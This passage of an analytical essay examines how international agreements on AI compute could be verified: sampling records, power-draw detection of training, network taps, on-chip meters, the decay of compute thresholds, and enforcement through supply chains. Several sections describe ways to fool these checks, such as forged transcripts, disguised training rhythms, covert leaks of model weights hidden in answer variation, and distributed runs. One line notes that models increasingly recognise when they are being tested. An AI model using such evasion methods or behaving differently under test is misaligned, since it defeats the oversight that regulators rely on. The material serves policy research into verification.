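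The re-run is the weakest step because a developer might construct a false transcript that passes it. Shavit adapted the test from proof of learning, a method for proving who trained a model, and other researchers soon found ways to fool that method. Verifying an agreement is even harder, since a government might spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. Shavit leaves a provably secure test to future work and suggests that verifiers could meanwhile collect secret tests, so forgers would not know what to prepare for.

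Committing to the data in advance also makes forgery harder, because the developer can't know which parameters the chips will record. But it is unclear how to do this for some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the training data are generated during the run. The working draft follows a request that a customer sends to a finished model, rather than a training run. The draft recommends starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

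### How many records to check

If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Each record is genuine with probability 1 − f, so all n are genuine with probability (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 300:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951

In the example, a developer who had falsified 216 of the 21,600 segments would have about a 5% chance of escaping. The result would be the same with 21 billion records, which is why random sampling is so attractive for large data centers. The working draft gives these figures:

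| Records checked | Chance of catching one if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula assumes that the verifier chooses at random which records to check, after the developer has committed to them. A developer who could predict the choice would falsify only the unchecked records.

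It also assumes that the records are complete. Suppose the developer used 2,000 of its chips for a secret job and kept no record of it. If all the existing records were genuine, the developer would pass no matter how many the verifier checked. The verifier therefore needs separate evidence that the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the chips' total work from physical measurements, such as power use, and comparing it with the declared jobs.

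Finally, the test has to recognise a false record when it sees one. If it recognises only a share q of them, the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − qf)^n

If q, the chance that checking a forged sample exposes it, is 50%, checking 300 samples detects a 1% violation only 78% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 600. If the developer has found a forgery that always passes, q is zero and no number of samples will reveal the violation.

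Genuine records can fail too. If a hardware fault spoils one record in a thousand, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of containing at least one spoiled record, and the verifier may suspect an honest developer. The working draft proposes that both sides agree beforehand on how to investigate such cases, but doesn't specify a procedure. One reader objected that a cheater could pass off real violations as false alarms until the verifier stopped taking alarms seriously. This is a serious problem for any test that involves judgement, such as deciding whether a conversation helped someone plan a crime.

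Sampling can show that forbidden use is rare, but not that it never happens, and even a small percentage of requests can be a large number. In the draft's example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day, so 1% is 170 million requests.

A violation of a fixed size also becomes harder to find as the total number of chips grows. A secret job on 1,000 chips occupies 1% of a data center with 100,000, so 300 samples would probably find it. The same job occupies 0.005% of a world stock of 20 million, so a verifier with no idea where to look would need about 60,000 samples.

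Shavit estimated how many inspectors a worldwide search would need for a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, this would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The estimate is already becoming too low, because the number of inspections needed at a fixed threshold grows in proportion to the world's total computing power. The stock in Shavit's estimate amounts to 30 million H100e. The world had 20 million in late 2025, and if that grew 2.5-fold in a year, it would reach 50 million by the end of 2026. The same search would then take about 390 inspectors, and almost 1,000 a year later at the same growth rate. A higher threshold would reduce the number.

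### Comparing the sources of evidence

| Method | What it shows | Whom the verifier must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | The cloud company | Companies already use them for billing |
| Power meter at the facility | Whether power use has the rhythm of training | Whoever installs and guards the meter | Meters exist; recognising training works in simulation |
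| Network taps | Whether incoming and outgoing data match the declared work | Whoever ensures that there are no other connections | Design with a small software simulation |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip performed | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Needs research and development |

Cloud companies already record the type and number of chips, the hours of use and the amount of network traffic. In the example, the bill would show 21.6 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could have performed 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so the bill is consistent with the declared 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP but also with about twice that amount.

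Bills are more useful for ruling out small customers. Reaching a threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 million H100-hours, or about half as many with 8-bit numbers. A customer that rented 300,000 hours can't have passed it unless it also rented from other companies. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold, without looking at customers' data or code.

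Cloud companies can also guess what a job is from its power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that programs trained on such data have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. The records are also only as reliable as the company that keeps them. Google, for example, trains its own models in its own data centers, so it would be reporting on itself.

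A power meter doesn't depend on the operator's honesty in the same way. When many chips train a model together, they all calculate at once, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once a second. Inference usually lacks this steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated data centers whose main job was either training or inference, with smaller training jobs in the background. Their program follows the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of the training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of the inference cases. The meter has to take at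 least two readings a second.

A day has 288 five-minute periods, so at that rate an honest site would cause about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the readings from a whole day and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Their most effective method of disguising training hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the program still caught 87% of the 200 simulated runs within a day.

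Disguising a run also made training less efficient. In experiments on a real chip, the most effective disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result, which would extend the 90-day run in the example to about 174 days. The increase fell to 81% after the researchers adjusted the training settings. Another disguise required 267% more compute, and the program caught every run that used it within six hours. The experiments used a model with only 30 million parameters, so the increase could be quite different for a leading model.

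The meter detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other programs with a similar cycle can also trigger it. It is most useful at sites whose operators claim to do only inference. The developer in the example has already declared a training run, so detecting one would not show whether the declaration is accurate.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device for every cable that connects a data center to the outside world. The device hashes the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier can later demand the data behind some of the hashes and check that it came from a declared job. The device is meant to make it very difficult to get the results of a secret job out of the data center, though it can't prevent the job from running.

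Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A piece of fused glass fibre splits the light signal on its way to the verifier and gives the operator an identical copy. The operator calculates the same hashes and can tell whether the device has sent anything else.

Some information could still escape, because a model's answers vary slightly for technical reasons and someone could hide a message in the variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak up to 40 megabits per second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would solve this, because any unexplained variation would then reveal a violation.

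Taps on a data center's outside cables reveal little about how a model was trained, because most training traffic stays inside. According to the working draft, monitoring training would probably require either a perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on the much faster internal links, perhaps recording only random samples.

On-chip metering would be the most direct way to measure training compute. An H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are meant for debugging and the operator can access them through the firmware. More secure designs add either a protected processor or thousands of small security circuits. One such set of circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. The estimate for adoption may be too pessimistic, since at the current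 growth rate new chips would make up most of the world's compute within a year.

Concentration makes on-chip meters easier to introduce but harder for a rival to trust. A few companies, almost all of them American, could add meters to nearly every new AI chip. China would have to trust readings from chips that Nvidia designed under American law, and the United States would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. Experts have no reliable way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden circuits, so Cankaya and colleagues avoid using processors that both sides would have to trust.

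Baker and colleagues recommend combining six layers of evidence: on-chip features, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. If three layers each had a 60% chance of detecting a violation and failed independently, together they would have a 94% chance of detecting it. But a government that controls both the site and its staff could weaken several layers at once. Baker and colleagues think the layers involving people could be ready soonest, while a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until research has made substantial progress.

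### What engineers have built so far

Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. Cloud records, coarse power monitoring and on-site inspections are rated currently deployable. But the mechanisms a treaty would most need, which are on-chip metering, proofs of training and controls built into the hardware, are among the least mature. One likely reason is that companies developed the mature methods for billing and maintenance, where they didn't have to worry about a hostile government falsifying the readings.

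The outlook for equipment that can be added to existing data centers is somewhat better than Ansari's April 2026 list suggests. The list doesn't include network taps as a separate mechanism. Ansari also noted that no published study had measured the false-alarm rate of detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues published one in October, although only for simulated facilities.

Several parts of a verification system already work on real hardware. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, though the probe would require far more access than a meter outside the building. Stock exchanges use network taps to keep evidence for regulators, and Deutsche Börse installed 60 of them in Frankfurt. Researchers have also built equipment that removes hidden signals from traffic at 100 gigabits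 per second, about 2,500 times faster than the simulation by Cankaya and colleagues, which ran at 39 megabits per second.

Researchers have made progress on repeating inference calculations exactly. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* reports reproducing the calculations of a model with 4 billion parameters by imitating the order in which the original chip added its numbers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software for one of its leading models that gives the same result every time. A reader of the draft accepted this evidence for inference but expected training to be much harder because each step depends on the ones before it.

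Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the trusted cluster. They let a developer prove mathematically that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow to check every request, but 100 chips could check a random sample of about 11,000 requests a day. If the whole sample passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. However, these proofs do not yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips, and most require the developer to disclose the model's architecture.

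The complete system exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration of their device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody knows how well the system would withstand a skilled attacker, and the working draft leaves that question to tests on a future prototype.

### Fewer sites to inspect, with more to steal

Large data centers make this kind of verification much cheaper. Every site needs guards, network devices, people to maintain those devices, and perhaps its own trusted cluster. Suppose this takes 20 people per site. The verifier would then need 4,000 people if the world's 20 million H100e were in 200 data centers of 100,000 each, and 400,000 people if they were in 20,000 data centers of 1,000 each.

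Having few operators also makes verification easier. To repeat a calculation exactly, the verifier must know the type of chip, the software version and how the operator divided the work among its chips. A company that uses the same setup everywhere has to explain it only once, whereas a thousand small operators might each have a different one.

But the largest sites also contain the most valuable secrets, including the parameters of leading models, their training data and customers' conversations. A one-terabyte model fits on an ordinary hard drive. If the verifier's government obtained a copy, it would gain the product of an enormous investment, and no later agreement could reliably undo that.

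The working draft therefore limits leaks to the verifier much more strictly than leaks to the developer. It would allow a slow leak from the monitored servers to the developer, because a trickle of data is of little use for running secret AI work. But the computers that repeat the calculations contain the verifier's equipment, and even a few bits leaked from them to the verifier might matter. These computers might fill only three server racks, so guards could protect them much more closely than a whole data center. Concentrating computing power leaves fewer places where such a leak could happen, but a single leak could reveal more.

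### Transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals often fail to limit their weapons because monitoring would have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Their cases include Iraq after the Gulf War.

In simplified form, an agreement needs a level of transparency t that satisfies:

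t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max

Here t_min is the least transparency that would reveal cheating, and t_max is the most that the inspected state can safely accept. If t_min is higher than t_max, no acceptable agreement exists, even if both sides would be better off with one. AI seems to be a difficult case because an inspector who could read everything in a data center could check compliance with almost any rule about its work, but could also steal the model.

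Shavit, Baker and colleagues, and Cankaya and colleagues all reply, in effect, that a trusted computer can examine the evidence and give the verifier only a short answer, which lowers t_min. Nuclear researchers have built devices on the same principle. One of them, CIVET, analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, three decades of research have failed to produce electronics that both sides trust for treaty verification, except for extremely simple circuits. Repeating part of a training run is far more complicated than analysing a radiation measurement. The draft paper proposes that each side bring its own computer and compare the answers, so that neither has to trust the other's. This approach is sensible,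 but nobody has yet tried it with a leading model.

Filtering data also doesn't prevent inspectors from learning about the building. They may see where the power enters, how the cooling works and who has access, which could help someone plan sabotage. The fewer data centers a country depends on, the more damage sabotage could do. Shavit suggests that a wary operator could remove the storage drives from selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site instead of admitting inspectors.

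A filter can't hide the result of a check, and sometimes the result is itself sensitive. If an agreement banned models above a certain score on a test of hacking ability, a rival would learn from a clean result that the developer's models were below that score. President Trump cited America's lead as his reason for not opening up American AI to China, and results of this kind could show whether that lead was real. Confirming that a developer had carried out a required safety test would reveal much less.

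## Which standards can be checked through compute

A verifier who knew exactly what every chip had calculated would still have to work out from those calculations whether a rule had been followed. To check a limit on training compute, the verifier would need to do little more than add up the calculations used in training. But if a rule required people to approve an AI system's decisions, the calculations would provide almost no evidence of whether they had done so.

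| Standard | What compute evidence can show | What else the verifier needs | Whether concentration helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report training runs above a threshold | Whether the developer had enough compute, and whether a long training job took place | Records of which jobs belong to which model; staff interviews | A lot, because few companies can do such runs |
| Stay below a compute cap | How much computation the known chips performed | Assurance that no large cluster is missing and that nobody split a run into parts | A lot, if the chips are in few buildings |
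| Deploy only approved models | Whether monitored chips ran an approved model, if the verifier can repeat samples of their work | A copy of each approved model; checks on small clusters | For large cloud services, but not for copies elsewhere |
| Test before release | That some job ran on the stated date | The results, and access to the model to repeat the test | Slightly, because there are fewer developers to visit |
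| Protect model weights | Whether unexplained data left a monitored site | Security audits, trial break-ins, staff vetting | Partly, because there are fewer sites to guard but each is a richer target |
| Keep human oversight | Almost nothing | Approval logs, interviews, observation of people at work | No |
| Refrain from certain research | Large experiments, and new methods in large training runs | Whistleblowers, code review, interviews, intelligence work | Only for large experiments |

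Rules about the machines themselves are the easiest to check. A since-revoked American executive order set a reporting threshold for clusters, which Ansari gives as 10^20 operations per second with fast networking. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rating, and an inspector could check whether a cluster meets the threshold by counting chips and looking at the cables.

Checking rules about training runs requires more information. An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks discusses an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every run above a set amount of computation. A monitor might ask how many chips each side has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. The answers would also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work.

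A cap uses the same measurements as a reporting rule but gives developers more reason to cheat. A developer unsure whether a run will cross a reporting threshold can report it anyway and lose little. Under a cap, the same developer would have to stop the run, so it has much more to gain from hiding chips or arguing about which jobs count.

A verifier could enforce a rule on approved models by keeping a list of either permitted or forbidden models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) leans towards a list of permitted models, because it is hard to prove that an unfamiliar model lacks a dangerous skill. Either list works only on monitored chips, and a finished model needs so few chips that it could easily run on unmonitored ones.

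For a testing rule, a hash of the parameters could prove that the developer released the same model it tested. The test itself is less reliable. According to Scher, evaluators cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A low score may therefore mean that the model is harmless or that the test failed to reveal its abilities.

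A model's weights are hard to protect because ordinary training leaves many copies of them on different chips and in checkpoints. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even perfect monitoring of a data center's cables would not reveal a copy that left before the monitoring began.

Inspectors can learn almost nothing about human oversight from the chips. A model that recommends a military target performs the same calculations whether an officer studies the recommendation for ten minutes or approves it unread. Approval logs would be better evidence, especially if they showed one officer approving fifty targets in a minute, but the inspected government would control those logs.

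Governments may therefore prefer the standards that are easiest to check, even if others matter more. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, and they disagreed on other points too. According to War on the Rocks, the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. An AI agreement could similarly limit training compute and leave out human oversight.

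### Restrictions on research

If an agreement limited only compute, developers could continue to make AI more capable with better algorithms and data. Some proposals would therefore also ban certain research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as does Barnett, and takes as his starting point a draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. He lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify such a ban:

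- Eight are for finding secret projects, such as whistleblower programmes, interviews, search warrants and sting operations.
- Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as resident auditors, automated code review and advance registration of research plans.
- Five examine what declared chips are doing.
- Three aim to keep dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading.

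Only five of the 28 depend on monitoring chips in use, because much AI research needs very few chips. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half required less than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s at 50% utilisation perform that many operations in three days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

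Compute monitoring is more useful when researchers try to apply what they have found. Practitioners report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want a large cluster. If the verifier monitors all the large clusters, it can review the code of each training run for methods that nobody knew before the ban. A group that did both its research and its training in secret would escape detection, but it could not use the large clusters.

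The concentration of expertise may help verification more than the concentration of chips. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could meaningfully advance the most capable models. An agency could interview many of them regularly, and would have a good chance of noticing if a dozen well-known researchers disappeared into a government laboratory. He also guesses that criminalizing the research would reduce total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

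This advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but no famous scientists. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects, and automated review the most promising way to check declared organisations. He is unsure how easy a research ban would be to verify overall.

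### Inferring activity from capacity

A country or company can have a lot of compute without using it to train leading models. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The five were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI labs inside Google and Meta. Epoch's later median estimates for them add up to about 38% of the 16 million H100 equivalents it thinks were in operation, assuming that chips take three months to install.

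The rest of the world's AI compute probably runs smaller developers' models, openly published models, image generators, biological models and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. A verifier who watched only the five leading developers would miss more than half of the world's AI compute. It would also usually be wrong to assume that a large data center is a training site.

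Even for a leading developer, total computing capacity is a poor guide to how much compute its training runs use. OpenAI divided its compute roughly equally between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If that was still true of OpenAI in 2025, its final training runs used less than about a quarter of its compute.

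At 50% utilisation, OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100e could perform about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, or 2,700 times the EU threshold. This shows that OpenAI could have crossed the threshold, but not how often it did. Low capacity is much better evidence because it can rule a company out, as a small cloud bill can. For example, a company with only 100 H100s would need more than six years to reach the threshold.

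The user of a site can also change without any visible change to the building. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e. A verifier whose inventory still listed the site under xAI would have the right number of chips but would question the wrong developer.

Capacity may become a better guide if the leading developers' share of compute grows. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and reach about 80% within five years, because each quadruples its compute annually while the world total triples. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their share did grow, a large data center would be more likely to serve one of these companies, but inspectors would still have to find out whether it was training a model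 or answering customers.

### How quickly a compute threshold loses its meaning

A compute threshold is useful only if it separates more capable models from less capable ones. Developers keep improving their algorithms and data, so they need less compute each year to reach the same capability. If the compute required falls by a factor of r every year, a capability that takes C operations to reach today will take C ÷ r^t after t years.

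Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 H100e can complete in about 23 days at 50% utilisation. If the requirement falls threefold a year, then after three years:

10^26 ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

100,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 3,700 H100e for the same 23 days

If it falls sixfold a year:

10^26 ÷ 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP

100,000 ÷ 6³ ≈ 460 H100e for the same 23 days

In both cases, a run that was ten times the EU threshold is now below it, and the cluster is too small for satellites to find reliably. The cluster drops below 10,000 H100e after about two years and one month at threefold a year, or about 15 months at sixfold.

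A developer could use even fewer chips by training for longer. Epoch AI finds economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, but a developer trying to avoid detection might accept the delay. Over nine months, about 8,500 H100e could complete the original run of 10^26 FLOP. After three years of threefold improvement a year, about 320 would be enough.

Published estimates of the annual improvement vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several, including a threefold improvement from a 2024 study, and gives its author Anson Ho's own best guess of tenfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates sixfold with its main method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations in small experiments, which imply about 2.2-fold a year at a scale of 10^23 FLOP. The highest of these estimates comes from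 MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly later developers match a capability that others have already reached.

| Annual improvement | Stated range | Source | Compute needed after three years | Cluster for a 23-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | None given | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 9,000 H100e |
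| 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 2024 study | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3,700 H100e |
| 6-fold | 2 to 50 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 460 H100e |
| 10-fold | 2 to 50 | Ho's best guess | 10^23 FLOP | 100 H100e |
| 60-fold | None given | MIRI | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | Less than one H100e |

The last row mainly shows the danger of extending a short trend. Few developers publish their training compute, so a single pair of models can distort an estimate. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year.

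Threefold is the best-supported of these rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a similar rate, 3.2-fold, based on the falling price of running open models after allowing for better hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Threefold is probably too low for planning, because the studies behind the lower figures mostly measure pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, and miss much of the recent progress in later stages.

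The decline may also slow down. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If other important improvements also work best at large scale, someone with a small cluster will benefit less from them than the published rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below any run that a standard would cover.

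### Distillation, inference and distributed training

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which transfers some of the stronger model's capability without repeating its training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used its R1 model to improve several versions of another model, Qwen2.5. On a test of advanced science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 33.8%. The smallest version came closer to R1 on a mathematics test, where it scored 83.9% and R1 scored 97.3%.

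Distillation is therefore most effective for narrow skills. Epoch's essay concludes that it can probably cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but not by the tenfold that many smaller developers would need to catch up. A standard aimed at one dangerous skill is harder to verify through compute, because a verifier would see only a small training run and would have to find out where the training data came from. The stronger model's provider might know, because distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens of its answers, which is a lot for one customer to request. However, a customer could spread the requests over many accounts.

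Developers can also use more computation after the initial training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. At inference, it can work through a problem at length or try many answers and choose the best. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which combined the two, improved results on some science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more of its effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

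Reinforcement learning still counts towards a threshold for total training compute, although the verifier has to add up many more jobs. Inference doesn't count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make repeated attempts. The EU threshold would cover the first model but not the second. The paper also rates 20 ways to govern inference. Components for 15 of them are already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

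Heavy inference requires many chips, so Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of it may be possible only on large clusters that a verifier already monitors. That is plausible for a service with millions of users, but less convincing for someone who needs one good answer, since even a hundred times the usual computation for a single question is affordable. Hardware is also improving quickly for inference. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold.

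Distributed training can keep each site below the size that satellites can reliably find, although it does not reduce the total compute. Twenty sites of 5,000 H100e would together have as many chips as the cluster in the example. Barnett reports that leading companies and small groups keep publishing better methods for dividing a run this way. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A chip registry would also help, because a divided run needs at least as many chips as an undivided one.

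### The frontier and fixed dangers

How much this erosion matters depends on what the standard is for. Some standards apply to whoever has the most capable models, such as a requirement that leading developers share their safety plans. The threshold for such a standard can rise as developers use more compute. Other standards aim to prevent a particular danger, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The danger stays the same while the compute needed to build such a model falls, so the threshold would have to fall too.

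Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A frontier threshold of 10^26 FLOP that kept pace would reach 1.25 × 10^28 after three years. A threshold for a fixed capability, also starting at 10^26, would drop to 3.7 × 10^24 if the compute needed for that capability fell threefold a year. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for long.

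Compute is likely to remain a good way to identify the frontier because better algorithms help all developers, and those with more chips can still do more. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, and Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can make up for a difference that large. Computing clusters are also getting bigger, which makes them easier to find. A verifier who followed the frontier could concentrate on a few companies and ignore thousands of smaller ones.

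A frontier threshold should be well below the compute used in the largest known training runs. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched on some tests. The EU threshold would have covered o1 but not R1. Someone also has to keep the threshold up to date. The AI Act allows the threshold to be changed but doesn't give a formula for doing so, and Ansari cites researchers who recommend raising it to 10^26.

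When a danger arises at a fixed level of capability, monitoring compute can give governments warning and time to prepare. The first developer to reach that level will probably have one of the world's largest clusters, which a verifier can see. Others will need more time to reach it with 10,000 H100e or fewer, about two years in the threefold example. Governments could use that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA or repair vulnerable software, and restrictions on research could lengthen it.

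The delay lasts only while the first developer keeps its model's weights private. Once a dangerous model's weights are public, nobody needs to repeat its training, so a threshold for training compute no longer delays others. Epoch AI finds that the best openly published models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later, the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks may not measure the capabilities Amodei meant.

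## When control of compute gives leverage over compliance

A verifier who has proved a violation still needs someone to make the violator stop. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways states exploit economic networks that run through a few central hubs. One is to gather the information that passes through a hub, which verification requires. The paper calls this the panopticon effect, after a prison design that let one guard watch every inmate. The other, the chokepoint effect, is to deny others access to the hub, which enforcement requires.

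One of Farrell and Newman's examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies can make SWIFT hand over data and shut out a country's banks, as long as they agree with each other. On the internet, the United States can obtain data from the companies at the hubs, but it lacks domestic institutions that would let it cut other states off. Control of a hub therefore gives a government leverage only if its own laws and agencies let it use that control. The two cases, which Farrell and Newman call a "plausibility probe", are good evidence that the mechanism exists but weak evidence of how often it changes a target's conduct.

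### Who can watch and who can withhold

| Supplier | What it can observe | What it can withhold | When the customer feels the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The customer's identity, chip-hours, power use and network traffic | Access to chips | Immediately |
| Chip designer | First buyers, and the location of chips that run its monitoring software | New chips, software updates and repairs | Over months, as rivals get newer chips |
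| Foundry | Which designs it makes, and how many | Production of new chips | Within months, once finished stock runs out |
| Equipment maker | Which factories have its machines | New machines, spare parts and maintenance | Within months for parts, over years for new machines |

Cloud providers resemble SWIFT most closely, because every job a customer runs passes through their machines. Ansari describes proposals for "know your customer" rules like those for banks. Providers would record each customer's owners, key staff and planned use of the chips. However, a customer turned away by one provider can divide its work among several others.

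Companies further up the supply chain are harder to replace but know less about how anyone uses the chips. ASML could hold back a country's chip industry for years, but it cannot tell whether a training run in Texas crossed a threshold. So inspectors and cloud providers would have to pass their evidence to the governments with power over designers, foundries and equipment makers, and those governments would have to believe it.

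Withholding supply can also leave the verifier unable to monitor compliance, so the threat to withhold it is most useful while nobody has to carry it out. A cloud provider that suspends a customer no longer sees the customer's work, and a country that has lost access to American chips has little reason to keep running American monitoring software.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to break a rule. It would gain G by cheating, the verifier would detect the violation with probability p, and the developer would then lose L. Cheating doesn't pay if:

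p × L > G, or L > G ÷ p

At a 90% chance of detection, the loss must exceed 1.1 times the gain. At 30%, it must exceed 3.3 times the gain.

If inspectors find a secret training run early enough to stop it, the developer also loses the gain from the run, which counts towards L. The further penalty then needs to be only 0.1 times the gain with a 90% chance of detection, or 2.3 times with a 30% chance.

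The condition assumes that the violator weighs expected gains against expected losses. A government that believed advanced AI would decide a war might see a gain larger than any loss a supplier could impose.

When the penalty is losing access to new chips, the size of the loss depends on how much supply others withdraw, how long the violator needs to replace it, and whether the supplier acts. In an invented example, a developer would gain $10 billion by cheating, and its full supply of new chips is worth $2 billion a month. Its expected loss is $2 billion multiplied by the four factors in the table.

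| Case | Chance of detection | Chance that the supplier acts | Share of supply withdrawn | Months until replaced | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 90% | 100% | 80% | 12 | $17.3 billion |
| Weak verification | 30% | 100% | 80% | 12 | $5.8 billion |
| Reluctant supplier | 90% | 50% | 80% | 12 | $8.6 billion |
| Partial embargo | 90% | 100% | 40% | 12 | $8.6 billion |
| Quick replacement | 90% | 100% | 80% | 6 | $8.6 billion |

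Only the first case deters the developer. Better inspections could not deter it in the last three, because even certain detection would raise the expected loss only from $8.6 billion to $9.6 billion.

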